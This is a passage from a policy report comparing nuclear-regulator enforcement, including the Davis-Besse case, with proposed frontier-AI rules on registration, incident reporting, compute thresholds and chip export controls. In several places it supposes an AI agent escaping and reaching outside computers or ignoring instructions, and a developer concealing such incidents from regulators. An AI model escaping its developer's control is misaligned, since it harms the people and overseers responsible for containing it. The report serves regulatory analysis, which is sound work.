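| Earned credit for only one of these | $180,000 | $288,000 |
| Earned credit for neither | $360,000 | $372,240 |

The Act sets a daily maximum for each violation, so the last figure is lower than the $576,000 that doubling the base would give. The NRC can go higher only by counting further days, which it may do when a company knew of a breach of level III or above and had a clear opportunity to correct it. New York's daily penalty for unregistered AI developers has no such condition. The NRC can also impose a penalty even when its calculation gives zero, and considers doing so when a company broke a rule on purpose to save money.

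These sums are small for a power company. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 a megawatt-hour takes in $40,000 an hour, or $180,000 in four and a half hours. Shutting it down for a day would cost $960,000 in sales, so the operator has more to fear from a shutdown order than from a penalty. Under the NRC's policy, the agency uses orders when it wants to stop a licensee's work, and does not set penalties so high that they put the licensee out of business.

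The total penalties are also small. According to the NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2024, the NRC took 73 escalated actions that year, a category that includes breaches of levels I to III, more serious reactor findings, and orders. It proposed 14 civil penalties totalling $188,000, all for users of radioactive materials. In 2025 it took 71 escalated actions and proposed $203,400 in penalties, again none for a reactor operator, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). In one 2025 case, the NRC followed the table of base penalties exactly and proposed $9,000, half the base for a small user, after Paramount Builders used radioactive material for purposes outside its licence.

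Even falsified records do not always lead to a penalty. In August 2024 the NRC issued a level III notice, without a penalty, to the operator of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia, where a senior technician had falsified radiation survey records. Mistras, a testing company, settled an apparent case of wilfully falsified calibration certificates through mediation. It promised improvements in a binding order, and the NRC dropped both the citation and the penalty.

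### A nuclear filing duty that resembles AI registration

Most American states license radioactive materials themselves. A company with a state licence must file a notice called Form 241 before working anywhere under the NRC's direct control. The NRC learns from these notices who is working where, much as New York will learn from its registration statements who is training large models.

Failing to file the form is normally a level III breach. It drops to level IV if the work has a low inspection priority and is brief or limited in scope, the company has not broken the rule before, and the NRC would not have inspected the site anyway. The last condition would be useful in AI law. When Larkfield, the invented developer, registered 90 days late, the delay did little damage if officials would only have added its name to a list, but if they would have wanted to examine its model, they missed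 an inspection.

If a company wilfully fails to file the form or get a licence, and there are signs that it did so to save money, the NRC can impose up to about three times the base penalty, and more in unusual cases. For a company that X-rays pipelines, three times the level III base penalty is $54,000. A similar rule in New York would let the office fine a developer more for hiding a training run than for forgetting to file the form.

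### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The NRC's commissioners approved a revised Enforcement Policy in November 2025. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025), a memorandum recording the decision, requires staff to seek the commissioners' approval for any further changes arising from President Trump's order to reform the agency or from the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to speed up nuclear licensing. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-24-0009*, Crowell (2025) welcomed the effort to tie severity levels more closely to risk.

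The revision took effect on 27 February 2026. In the Federal Register, the NRC (2026) listed new guidance on individuals, new examples of how to rate certain breaches and a separate section on lost radioactive material, but did not list any change to the method for calculating penalties. In July, the NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026) added a quicker process for the panels that decide cases and guidance on how to treat employees who report wrongdoing that they deliberately took part in.

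The NRC is changing its inspections more than its penalties. In February 2026, NRC staff proposed changes that could cut direct inspection hours at power reactors by 38% and security inspection hours by about half, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). The next month, the NRC (2026) approved a more streamlined programme, citing the industry's sustained performance. With less inspection, the NRC will depend more on what operators tell it, and inspectors will be less likely to find faults that operators hide.

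### The corroded reactor at Davis-Besse

The best-known American case of misleading answers to a nuclear regulator involved Davis-Besse, an Ohio nuclear plant operated in 2001 by FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company. Control rods enter the reactor through nozzles in its heavy steel lid, called the reactor head. If cooling water leaks, the boric acid in it can become concentrated and eat through the steel.

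Engineers had found cracked nozzles at another plant, so in August 2001 the NRC asked operators to describe their past inspections. It also asked operators of the plants at greatest risk to justify running them beyond 31 December without a new inspection. FirstEnergy's replies that autumn made its earlier inspections seem more thorough than they had been. Boric acid deposits had hidden part of the head, and workers had not removed them all. NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant down, but accepted a compromise that let it run until 16 February 2002.

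In March 2002, workers repairing a nozzle found a cavity about the size of a football. Acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, and only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick held in the high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, causing a serious accident. The emergency systems might have controlled it, but the plant had been running without the strong steel barrier that its safety case relied on.

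The NRC did not let the plant restart until March 2004. In April 2005 it proposed a civil penalty of $5.45 million, the largest in its history, and FirstEnergy paid it that year. The maximum was then little more than $100,000 per violation per day, so the NRC could reach $5.45 million only by penalizing violations for multiple days. The penalty was about 27 times the total of all penalties the NRC proposed in 2025.

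In January 2006, FirstEnergy accepted a deferred prosecution agreement and acknowledged that prosecutors could prove that employees acting on its behalf had knowingly made false statements to the NRC. It agreed to pay $28 million, including $4.3 million for community projects. This brought its total payments to $33.45 million. The shutdown cost FirstEnergy about $600 million in repairs and replacement electricity, roughly 18 times as much.

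FirstEnergy could have avoided much of that cost by inspecting the head properly in earlier years. But by autumn 2001, an honest answer would probably have brought an immediate shutdown. The managers had a strong commercial reason to keep the plant running until its planned spring shutdown, and a discount on a civil penalty would hardly have changed that. The false answers kept the plant running only 47 days past the NRC's original date.

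The NRC was partly to blame. Its inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency had let the plant run into February largely to limit the financial effect on FirstEnergy. A truthful report would have given NRC staff a much better case for the shutdown order, but they could also have insisted on an inspection when they could not verify the company's answers.

### A conviction without a ban

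Prosecutors charged three people over the answers: David Geisen, a design engineering manager, Andrew Siemaszko, an engineer, and Rodney Cook, a contractor. They charged no senior executives. In October 2007 a jury convicted Geisen on three of five counts and acquitted Cook. The judge gave Geisen three years' probation, including four months of home confinement, and a $7,500 fine. Another jury convicted Siemaszko in 2008, and he also received probation and a fine.

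In January 2006, the NRC had already banned Geisen from nuclear work for five years, with immediate effect. He challenged the ban before a licensing board, which set it aside in August 2009 by two votes to one, even though a jury had convicted him over the same answers. NRC staff had to prove their case only on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than the criminal trial required.

The outcomes differed because the two cases required different proof. The judge had told the jury that it could convict Geisen if he had deliberately avoided learning the truth, but NRC staff had accused him of actually knowing that the answers were false. The verdict did not show which the jury believed, so the board's majority refused to treat it as proof of knowledge. They heard the evidence themselves and decided that Geisen had probably not known. In 2010, the NRC's commissioners let that decision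 stand, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction.

The deliberate misconduct rule still allows this outcome. The NRC can cite a company for careless disregard, but an individual commits deliberate misconduct only by acting voluntarily and intentionally. An AI statute could avoid the problem by stating, in both its criminal offence and any rule for banning executives, that deliberately avoiding the truth counts as knowledge.

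An immediate ban can also harm someone who later wins. Geisen had been out of the industry for more than three and a half years when the board ruled. A legislature that lets a regulator ban AI managers immediately should require a hearing within weeks and have the ban lapse if the regulator isn't ready for it.

### Lingen and Sellafield

The Euratom Treaty, which governs civilian nuclear material in the European Union, sets unusual sanctions for companies that break the rules on tracking nuclear material. Under Article 83, the European Commission can warn a company, withdraw special benefits such as financial help, put it under outside administration for up to four months, or take away its nuclear material, but it cannot impose a fine.

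In August 1990 the Commission used the third of these sanctions and put Advanced Nuclear Fuels, which made reactor fuel in Lingen, Germany, under administration for four months. The company had lost control of its accounts for nuclear material, and some uranium had gone to the United States without the required declaration, apparently by mistake. The company challenged the decision, but the EU's Court of Justice dismissed the case in 1993.

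Administration deals with the cause of an accounting failure more directly than a fine, because an outsider can take over the work the company did badly. It also goes further than the monitoring of Binance and TD Bank, where monitors check and report on the company but leave its managers in charge. An AI regulator could ask for an administrator with authority over incident reporting alone. The administrator would need to read logs and overrule engineers, so the regulator would have to find someone who understood the company's models and did not work for a rival.

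In October 2024, a British court imposed a criminal fine of £332,500 on the state-owned company that runs Sellafield, a large site in north-west England that stores and treats nuclear waste. The court also ordered the company to pay about £53,000 in costs. The Office for Nuclear Regulation had prosecuted it for not following its approved security plan between 2019 and 2023. The company had failed to adequately protect sensitive nuclear information on its computer network and had missed annual checks of its systems. It pleaded guilty in June 2024.

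The regulator had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses. The company was guilty because it had not followed its approved plan, so prosecutors did not have to prove that an attack had succeeded. New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach in civil law by penalising large developers that break their own published safety frameworks. But in Britain a regulator approves the security plan, while New York's developers write their own frameworks and so can reduce their risk of a penalty by promising less.

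Sellafield's fine was less than 0.02% of its annual budget of more than £2 billion, and the money ultimately came from taxpayers. A conviction can still embarrass managers and force them to answer questions in public. But four months under an administrator would probably have changed the company's daily work more than the fine did, and would have taken no money from cleaning up the site.

### Does punishment make companies less candid?

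In 2025, 56 of the NRC's 71 escalated actions (79%) were notices without a penalty, which the NRC says demonstrates that most licensees find and correct breaches themselves. But a licensee pays nothing for a first non-wilful level III breach if it corrects the problem promptly, even when an NRC inspector found it. The percentage is therefore better evidence of how well licensees respond to problems than of how many they disclose.

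Nobody can count the reports that companies did not write, so the best evidence comes from rule changes or differences between companies. In 2001 Denmark made air traffic controllers' incident reports confidential and largely protected the people who filed them from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year after the change. Many of the new reports presumably covered minor events, but the rise suggests that controllers had left many incidents unreported because they feared punishment.

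Protection for those who report works better when officials are also looking for breaches. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American companies that voluntarily disclosed breaches of environmental law. Companies were more likely to come forward if they had recently faced enforcement, such as an inspection, and if they had immunity for what they disclosed, which fits the theory behind responsive regulation. Air traffic controllers are individuals and the environmental study looked at companies, so neither result transfers directly to AI developers. Both still point towards lighter treatment for those who report.

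An unrealistic rule can also encourage concealment. In 2002 the Tokyo Electric Power Company admitted that it had falsified inspection records at its reactors for years, including records of cracks. Japan then had no technical standard for deciding whether a reactor with a small crack could safely keep running, so an engineer who reported a harmless crack might cause a long, expensive shutdown. The government later introduced such a standard, along with heavier penalties. AI regulators could reduce the temptation to hide incidents by announcing which kinds would not normally lead them to suspend a model.

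The NRC's rules on inaccurate information give companies a reason to correct errors quickly. The NRC generally takes no action over an error if the licensee finds and corrects it before the NRC relies on the information or asks about it. It normally takes action if the correction comes later. Suppose Larkfield reports that an escaped AI agent reached two outside computers, then discovers that the agent reached a third. Under a similar rule, Larkfield would avoid a penalty if it told the office at once, but probably not if it waited until an official asked.

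The NRC does not normally cite a licensee for failing to report a condition it was unaware of, but it normally does if the licensee knew the facts and did not realise they were reportable. On its own, this policy could reward a company for not looking for problems, but reactor operators must also carry out regular tests, and skipping one is a separate breach. AI laws that excuse developers for not reporting what they were unaware of would need a similar duty to monitor agents and keep logs.

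Employees need protection too, since they often know about a problem before the company admits it. The NRC rates retaliation against a worker who raises a safety concern partly by how senior the responsible manager is. It can reach level I if an executive was involved and the retaliation made other workers across the site less willing to speak up. The NRC also acts when fear is widespread but nobody has proved retaliation in a particular case. The NRC (2026) sent the nuclear company Holtec a "chilling effect letter" after an inspection found a *chilled work environment*, where workers are reluctant to raise concerns.

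This evidence gives little support to the idea that every penalty reduces candour. People and companies seem to report more when they expect mild treatment for honest reports and think that officials may find the problem anyway. Davis-Besse shows that, even with mild treatment, a company may lie if the truth would lead to a costly shutdown, so the regulator needs evidence that does not come from the company.

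### Where AI differs from nuclear power

The NRC knows where every licensed reactor is, and an operator can't move one to another country to avoid the rules. A data centre is also hard to move, but an AI developer can rent computers in several countries and switch between them. It can also copy a trained model to another site in hours. An order to close one building would therefore do less to stop a model than to stop a reactor.

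Inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the result with the company's accounts. At Lingen, officials could establish that nuclear material had left the plant because a given quantity of uranium can be in only one place. Someone who steals an AI model copies it and leaves the original behind, so counting files would not reveal the theft. AI chips are easier to count, and a record of their locations could support a duty to report computing use, but inspectors could not tell from it whether someone had copied a model or an agent had escaped.

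The NRC also stations *resident inspectors* at every nuclear power plant, where they watch the work and talk to staff. Inspectors can still miss problems, as they did with the corrosion at Davis-Besse. But an operator hiding a problem has to deceive people who are on site every day, as well as the office that reads its reports. New York's AI office will have no comparable staff inside developers. The closest equivalent would be the FRONTIER Act's private assessors, whom the developers would pay.

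Nuclear engineers have had decades to agree on how thick a reactor wall must be and how much leakage is acceptable. Davis-Besse's licence allowed no leakage through the metal that contains the reactor's cooling water, so the breach was clear once workers found the hole. AI developers and regulators have no comparable figure for how often an agent may ignore an instruction. An AI regulator that copied the severity levels would therefore struggle to tell a level II incident from a level III one, and companies would dispute its choices.

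The duty to give complete and accurate information depends much less on such standards. An official can prove that a developer hid an escaped agent by comparing the developer's report with its logs, without first deciding how safe the agent should have been. AI legislators could adopt that duty now and postpone finer grading of technical faults until engineers agree on how to measure them.

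## How a breach is detected and proved

Officials can catch a false report by comparing it with the developer's logs, but a developer that has never registered has sent no report to compare. New York's public list of registered companies won't show which other companies should be on it. Officials have to learn from another source that an unregistered company exists and that its model is large enough to be covered. If the penalty depends on intent, they must also prove what the company's managers knew.

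### Where the evidence comes from

A developer's own documents are often sufficient to prove that it filed late. If Larkfield, the invented developer, registers in June and then publishes a report showing that it began training a model in March, the two dates establish the breach. The documents are much less useful for finding what the company left out. For example, an incident report gives the date of the incident, but the 72-hour deadline runs from when staff learned of it, and that date may appear only in their messages.

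Suppliers' records can expose a company that has filed nothing. A cloud company's invoices show who rented how many chips and for how long, and a chip maker's sales records show who first bought them. An official who found that an unregistered company had rented 25,000 chips for three months would have good reason to write to it. But the invoices would not show whether the company had trained one large model, run 50 small experiments or answered its own users' questions. The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill, would not require suppliers to report any of this.

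Auditors see more of what happens inside a company. The U.S. House text of the bill would require every large developer to pay for a yearly audit and give the auditor access to the records, staff and systems reasonably needed for it. An auditor might discover that an incident went unreported or that a safety test never took place. But the audit would measure compliance with the company's own safety framework, so the auditor might never check the size of a training run. The developer could also stop the auditor from copying or removing documents. If someone later deleted a log, the auditor might only be able to testify from memory about what it contained.

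Whistleblowers are the best source on intent, because they may have heard a manager decide not to file. They may also know only part of what happened, so officials still need messages or logs to support their account. The federal bill would let any member of the public report an incident in confidence, but it would neither protect employees who did so from dismissal nor offer a reward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. At those rates, a whistleblower would receive at most $27,000 of the $90,000 that Larkfield could owe New York, which is little compensation for a lost career.

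A published model proves that its developer has trained something, and officials can check the developer's name against the register. But they can't reliably infer how much computing went into training a model from how good it is. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet performed almost identically at predicting text after the first stage of training, yet because of later training they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Models that a company uses only internally leave no public trace.

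Formal requests for documents can fill many of these gaps, but officials need to know whom to ask. The European Commission can demand a model provider's records before it accuses anyone. The FRONTIER Act gives officials no comparable general power. They could obtain an assessor's working papers on a very large developer, but Larkfield is too small for that rule. The Attorney General would have to sue Larkfield first, then get its logs through *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant documents. If the suit were based on guesswork, a judge might dismiss it before discovery. A grand jury can demand documents earlier, but only in a criminal investigation, and late registration would not be a crime.

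### Proving that a model is above the threshold

Most of the American duties apply only if a developer has used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. No meter outside the company records that number. Officials can estimate it from the hardware:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

*Utilisation* is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into training calculations. It is always well below 100% because chips wait for data and for one another, and some fail.

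Suppose Larkfield trains a model on 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision that developers often use for training. At full speed the run would total 25,000 × 10^15 × 8.64 million, or about 2.16 × 10^26 operations. The actual total depends on utilisation.

| Utilisation | Total operations | Above 10^26? |
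|---|---|---|
| 35% | 7.6 × 10^25 | No |
| 40% | 8.6 × 10^25 | No |
| 45% | 9.7 × 10^25 | No |
| 50% | 1.08 × 10^26 | Yes |

The run crosses the threshold at a utilisation of about 46%. An official with the cloud invoices would know the number of chips and days, but not the utilisation. If every figure between 35% and 50% were equally likely, the chance that Larkfield had crossed the threshold would be about 25%. That would not meet even the civil standard of proof, so the government would need Larkfield's logs to win.

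Officials can check the result by multiplying the number of parameters in the model by the number of *tokens* (pieces of text) it trained on, and by six. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 75 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10^25. Anyone can count the parameters if the developer has published the weights, but the number of tokens is usually secret. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and learns from the results. The FRONTIER Act would count that stage and any fine-tuning towards the total.

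Outsiders' estimates can be wrong by more than the table suggests. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. These totals include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. One participant there had estimated that a version of Claude Opus took 3 × 10^26 operations, but now guessed that Anthropic had used half as many chips and 16-bit rather than 8-bit arithmetic. Half the chips at half the speed would mean about a quarter of the operations, or 7.5 × 10^25, which would put the model below the 10^26 line instead of above it.

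The disclosure also weakens the threshold as a test of which models matter. Under the federal bill, a developer with one model above 10^26 FLOPs would have to register but would not have to report an incident involving a smaller model. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said relying on the threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers, although McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals.

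If the threshold were lowered to 10^25, Larkfield's utilisation would not matter, because even the lowest figure in the table is more than seven times that. The doubtful cases would be smaller models, about which officials know less. The research group Epoch AI notes that developers are less likely to document such models publicly. Under the federal bill, the Under Secretary of Commerce, who runs the scheme, could raise the threshold but not lower it.

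*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) treats the threshold as a trigger for closer scrutiny, such as testing the model, and recommends that regulators update it and add other measures. A rough number is sensible for that purpose but is a weaker basis for a penalty, because a company fined for crossing the threshold can fairly ask the government to show that it did.

### Duties to send data regularly

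In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that companies report every quarter if they planned, within six months, to train an AI model with more than 10^26 operations or to acquire a large computing cluster. A cluster counted if its chips were linked by a fast network and could together perform more than 10^20 operations a second, enough to reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days. Officials can prove that a cluster exists much more easily than they can prove what it was used for, so the cluster reports would have helped them check the training reports. The proposal relied on an executive order by President Biden. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never made the rule final.

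Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed going further. Auditors of the largest data centres would receive anonymised reports on how customers used the chips. They might also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not respond in time might be being used for an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but nothing about the calculation. Belfield assumed that frontier training would keep needing huge, visible data centres, and acknowledged that better algorithms would weaken the case. Anthropic's figures suggest that this has begun to happen.

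More recent bills base reporting duties on danger rather than computing power. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026. It would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering them, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The department would decide which models to cover, in consultation with developers and other experts, so it could drop the 10^26 threshold. But the discovery of a capability is harder to date than an event such as an explosion. If a model does well on a test of hacking skills in March and staff understand the result in May, the company and the department could disagree about when the seven days began. The bill has not become law and will lapse with the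 current Congress in January 2027 unless it is enacted first.

The FRONTIER Act would require quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, much like New York's. The company would still decide what to include, but because each summary has a fixed due date, officials could notice a missing one and ask about it the next day. When a developer files no incident reports, officials can't tell from that alone whether it had no incidents or hid one.

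Legislators could extend that advantage to incident reports by requiring a *nil return*, a signed statement each quarter that no reportable incident had occurred. A company that hid an incident would then have to submit a false statement, and a prosecutor could charge the person who knowingly signed it.

Continuous records would allow a fuller check. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed that each company log all its computing in a database, with the chip-hours, type of work, user and model for every job. An auditor could add up the entries and compare the total with the chips the company owns. They thought a company determined to deceive auditors could defeat the basic version, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. An error of that size would still leave it unclear whether a run logged at 9.7 × 10^25 operations had crossed the threshold.

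In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic voluntarily published figures on how it divides its computing between activities. It also planned to give outside evaluators about as much internal access as its own risk teams have. Voluntary figures help officials learn what a normal report looks like, but a company can stop publishing them at any time.

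### Export controls as a test

American export law shows how well officials can detect breaches when the evidence is physical. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China. Unlike training runs, chips have serial numbers, buyers and shipping papers.

Under the Export Control Reform Act, the Commerce Department can impose a civil penalty of about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, without proving that the exporter knew the rule. It can also ban a company from exporting. A wilful breach is a crime, with up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. An illegal sale of $100 million in chips could therefore bring a civil penalty of $200 million, but a penalty based on transaction value could not be calculated for an unregistered training run, which has no sale price.

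In October 2025, the Texas company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling and illegal exports. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The shipping papers misdescribed the goods, but investigators traced more than $50 million that the company had received to China. In the wider investigation, officials seized more than $50 million in chips and cash.

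Payments were also central to a case prosecutors brought in August 2025 against two people who ran ALX Solutions, a small Californian exporter. Its papers named freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia as the recipients of at least 21 shipments. According to the complaint, those companies did not appear to have paid for the goods, while firms in Hong Kong and China had sent ALX money, including $1 million in one transfer. Agents then found that phones from the company's office contained messages about avoiding the export rules. The alleged exports began almost three years before the arrests.

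In both cases, investigators compared two records made by different people. An AI regulator could similarly compare records of who pays for large amounts of computing with its list of who has registered. But both smuggling cases came to light, so we can't tell from them what share of smuggling officials catch.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was his first acknowledgement that Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China this way. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported that Huang maintained the company had complied with export controls, and that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

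Senators asked Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, about sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang denied having believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips and referred to recent media reports that raised questions about the company. Nvidia has a team that checks buyers and a new tool for detecting smuggling, but Huang wrote that "no company alone can stop smuggling". If the manufacturer can lose track of its chips after the first sale, an AI regulator cannot learn from the manufacturer's sales records alone who is using them.

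The Chip Security Act is meant to address this. It would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for checking whether someone has diverted them. That could mean inspections, statements from the company or a signal from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A signal can prove a chip's maximum distance from a server, because nothing travels faster than light. If the chip answers within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres. That may be enough to show that the chip is not in Beijing, but it doesn't show which building the chip is in or what it is calculating.

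The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could implement the requirements. The version of the bill that a House committee passed that month gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose the mechanism. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objected that the inspections listed in the bill were merely "periodic" and that surprise visits would provide much better evidence.

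The bill's prospects improved in December. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed including a group of chip export bills in the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Negotiators included the Chip Security Act in the text they released on 8 December. That text was due to go to the House Rules Committee the next day and then to both chambers for a final vote, Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported. In the House committee's March version, the duty covered only chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad, so it would not help New York find a training run in its own state.

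### Gaps with an innocent cause

Missing data often have an innocent explanation, and a second record can distinguish an outage from concealment without any evidence about motive. Suppose a future law required Larkfield to report the location of its 25,000 chips every hour, and the reports stopped for six hours. If the data centre had lost power, its electricity meter would show a drop and its other customers would have lost service too. If the meter showed the chips running at full load throughout, a power cut would not explain the gap, and Larkfield would need to give another reason.

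Wrong formats cause similar trouble, as they did in British investment firms' trade reports. A regulator's system can limit the damage by confirming each file and listing the records it rejects. A company that fixes a rejected file the same day has only made a mistake, but it cannot claim that it was unaware if it ignores the notices for a month.

Disputes over definitions are harder to settle because both sides may have accurate data. Suppose Larkfield uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to generate artificial training text for it. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts both, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The FRONTIER Act does not mention the generation of training data, so Larkfield could argue that it was below the threshold. Numerical precision could also cause disputes, because the bill would count 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, although a chip performs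 about twice as many 8-bit operations in the same time. The Commerce Department could prevent many of these disputes by publishing a method of calculation, and a developer could protect itself by writing down its own method before training starts.

The government normally has to prove a breach, even when only the company has the logs. A legislature could partly change that by requiring the company to explain itself once officials had proved certain facts, such as that it had rented enough chips to reach 10^26 operations at 50% utilisation. Larkfield would then have to produce its logs, and the case would end if they showed 40% utilisation. This would be little extra work for an honest developer, since engineers already track utilisation to avoid wasting expensive chips. The law would also have to require developers to keep the logs, or a company could be penalised for failing to produce records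 it had no duty to keep.

In American federal courts, if a company loses electronic records that it should have kept for a lawsuit, the judge can tell the jury to presume the records were unfavourable to the company only after finding that it meant to deprive the other side of them. Losing them through disk failure or carelessness is not enough. An AI statute could apply the same test to missing telemetry in civil cases. In a criminal trial, the prosecutor would still have to prove every element of the offence, and missing data would seldom be enough without a message or a witness to explain the gap.

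## Whether penalties change what companies do

Much of a penalty's value comes from its effect on companies that never pay it. If the prospect of a fine persuades Larkfield, the invented developer, to register on time, officials get their information without a hearing or a lawsuit. The standard model of how people respond to that prospect comes from the economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), first published in 1968.

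### When a breach pays

Becker assumed that people break a rule if they expect to do better by breaking it than by spending the same time and money lawfully. For a company that cares only about its average profit, a breach pays when:

gain > probability of punishment × penalty

The *gain* is how much more the company earns or saves by breaking the rule than by complying. The *probability of punishment* is the chance that officials find the breach, prove it and impose a penalty. If they find half of all late registrations and penalise 60% of those, the probability is 30%. The *penalty* is the full cost of the punishment to the offender, including any prison sentence, which Becker converted into money.

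A fine is only part of that cost. Suppose Larkfield owes $900,000 under the FRONTIER Act for registering 90 days late, but pays three years afterwards. If it can earn 10% a year on its money, the fine costs it about $676,000 in today's terms. Suppose it also loses a customer worth $2 million in profit, and a judge stops its training run for five days. If Larkfield rents its 25,000 chips for $2 an hour each, the idle chips cost another $6 million. The total is about $8.7 million, of which the fine is 8%. At a 30% probability of punishment, the expected cost is $2.6 million.

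Those figures are invented, but a stoppage can easily cost more than a fine. At Davis-Besse, the corroded nuclear plant, the shutdown cost the operator about 18 times as much as its civil penalty and criminal settlement together. Damage to reputation is a less dependable deterrent, because customers may never hear about a late form or may not care.

In the formula, doubling the probability has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Becker showed that this holds only for people who are indifferent to risk. People who like risk respond more to a higher probability, and cautious people to a higher penalty. *Economics of Criminal Behaviour*, a survey of research mostly on ordinary crime, found that most studies supported a deterrent effect from the probability of punishment and, to a lesser degree, from its severity. Company boards may view risk differently from people who commit ordinary crimes,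 so the finding may not apply to them.

Becker also pointed out that a fine costs society very little because it only transfers money, whereas detection uses staff and equipment. If offenders are indifferent to risk, a government could therefore save money by catching very few of them and imposing enormous fines on those it catches. In practice, a judge may refuse to impose a ruinous fine on a company for filing a form late.

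### Penalties beside a leading developer's revenue

In a securities filing, Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. The table uses that figure only as an example of size, alongside Larkfield's $1.6 million a day. The American rates come from New York's statute and the bill text in *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

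| Maximum penalty for a 90-day breach | Amount | Time Larkfield needs to take in that sum | Time Anthropic needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, late registration | $90,000 | 79 minutes | 42 seconds |
| FRONTIER Act, late registration | $900,000 | 13 hours | 7 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, late report | $90 million | 55 days | 12 hours |
| EU, 3% of turnover | $18 million for Larkfield; $2.04 billion for Anthropic | 11 days | 11 days |

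The last row assumes that Anthropic's annual turnover is $68 billion, four times its third-quarter revenue. The European Commission would use turnover from the previous financial year, which is much lower because the company is growing so fast. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, or $5.6 billion a year at that rate. A 3% fine would then be $168 million, less than one day's revenue a year later.

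A slow case can also lead to a larger fine for a growing company. A fixed fine shrinks relative to the company's size, but a turnover-based fine grows with the company if the Commission uses turnover from the year before its decision, as it does in competition cases.

### What the company gains

Comparing a penalty with a company's revenue shows whether the company could afford it, but not whether the breach was profitable, because revenue does not measure what the company gained from the breach. A developer that registers late, for example, would have sold nearly the same services if it had registered on time.

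Registering costs little. If the form takes lawyers 40 hours at $500 an hour, a company that never files saves $20,000, and one that files late saves less because it only postpones the work. Never filing would lose the company money on average if the probability of punishment were above 22% at New York's rate, or above 2.2% at the FRONTIER Act's. Either penalty could therefore deter a company that found the form a nuisance, but neither would do much about a company that forgot to file, because it never weighed the penalty against the savings.

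Registering late does not save a company time, because it does not have to wait for approval. Delay benefits the company only if secrecy is valuable, as when Larkfield hid its training run to raise an extra $50 million.

A developer can gain far more by hiding an incident. Suppose an honest report would lead it to withdraw its model for two weeks and lose profit equal to 40% of its normal revenue for that period. By staying silent, Larkfield would then gain about $9.2 million, and a developer with Anthropic's revenue would gain about $1.03 billion. The next table compares those gains with the expected penalty, at the maximum rates, for three probabilities of punishment.

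| Breach | Gain | Expected penalty at 10% | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
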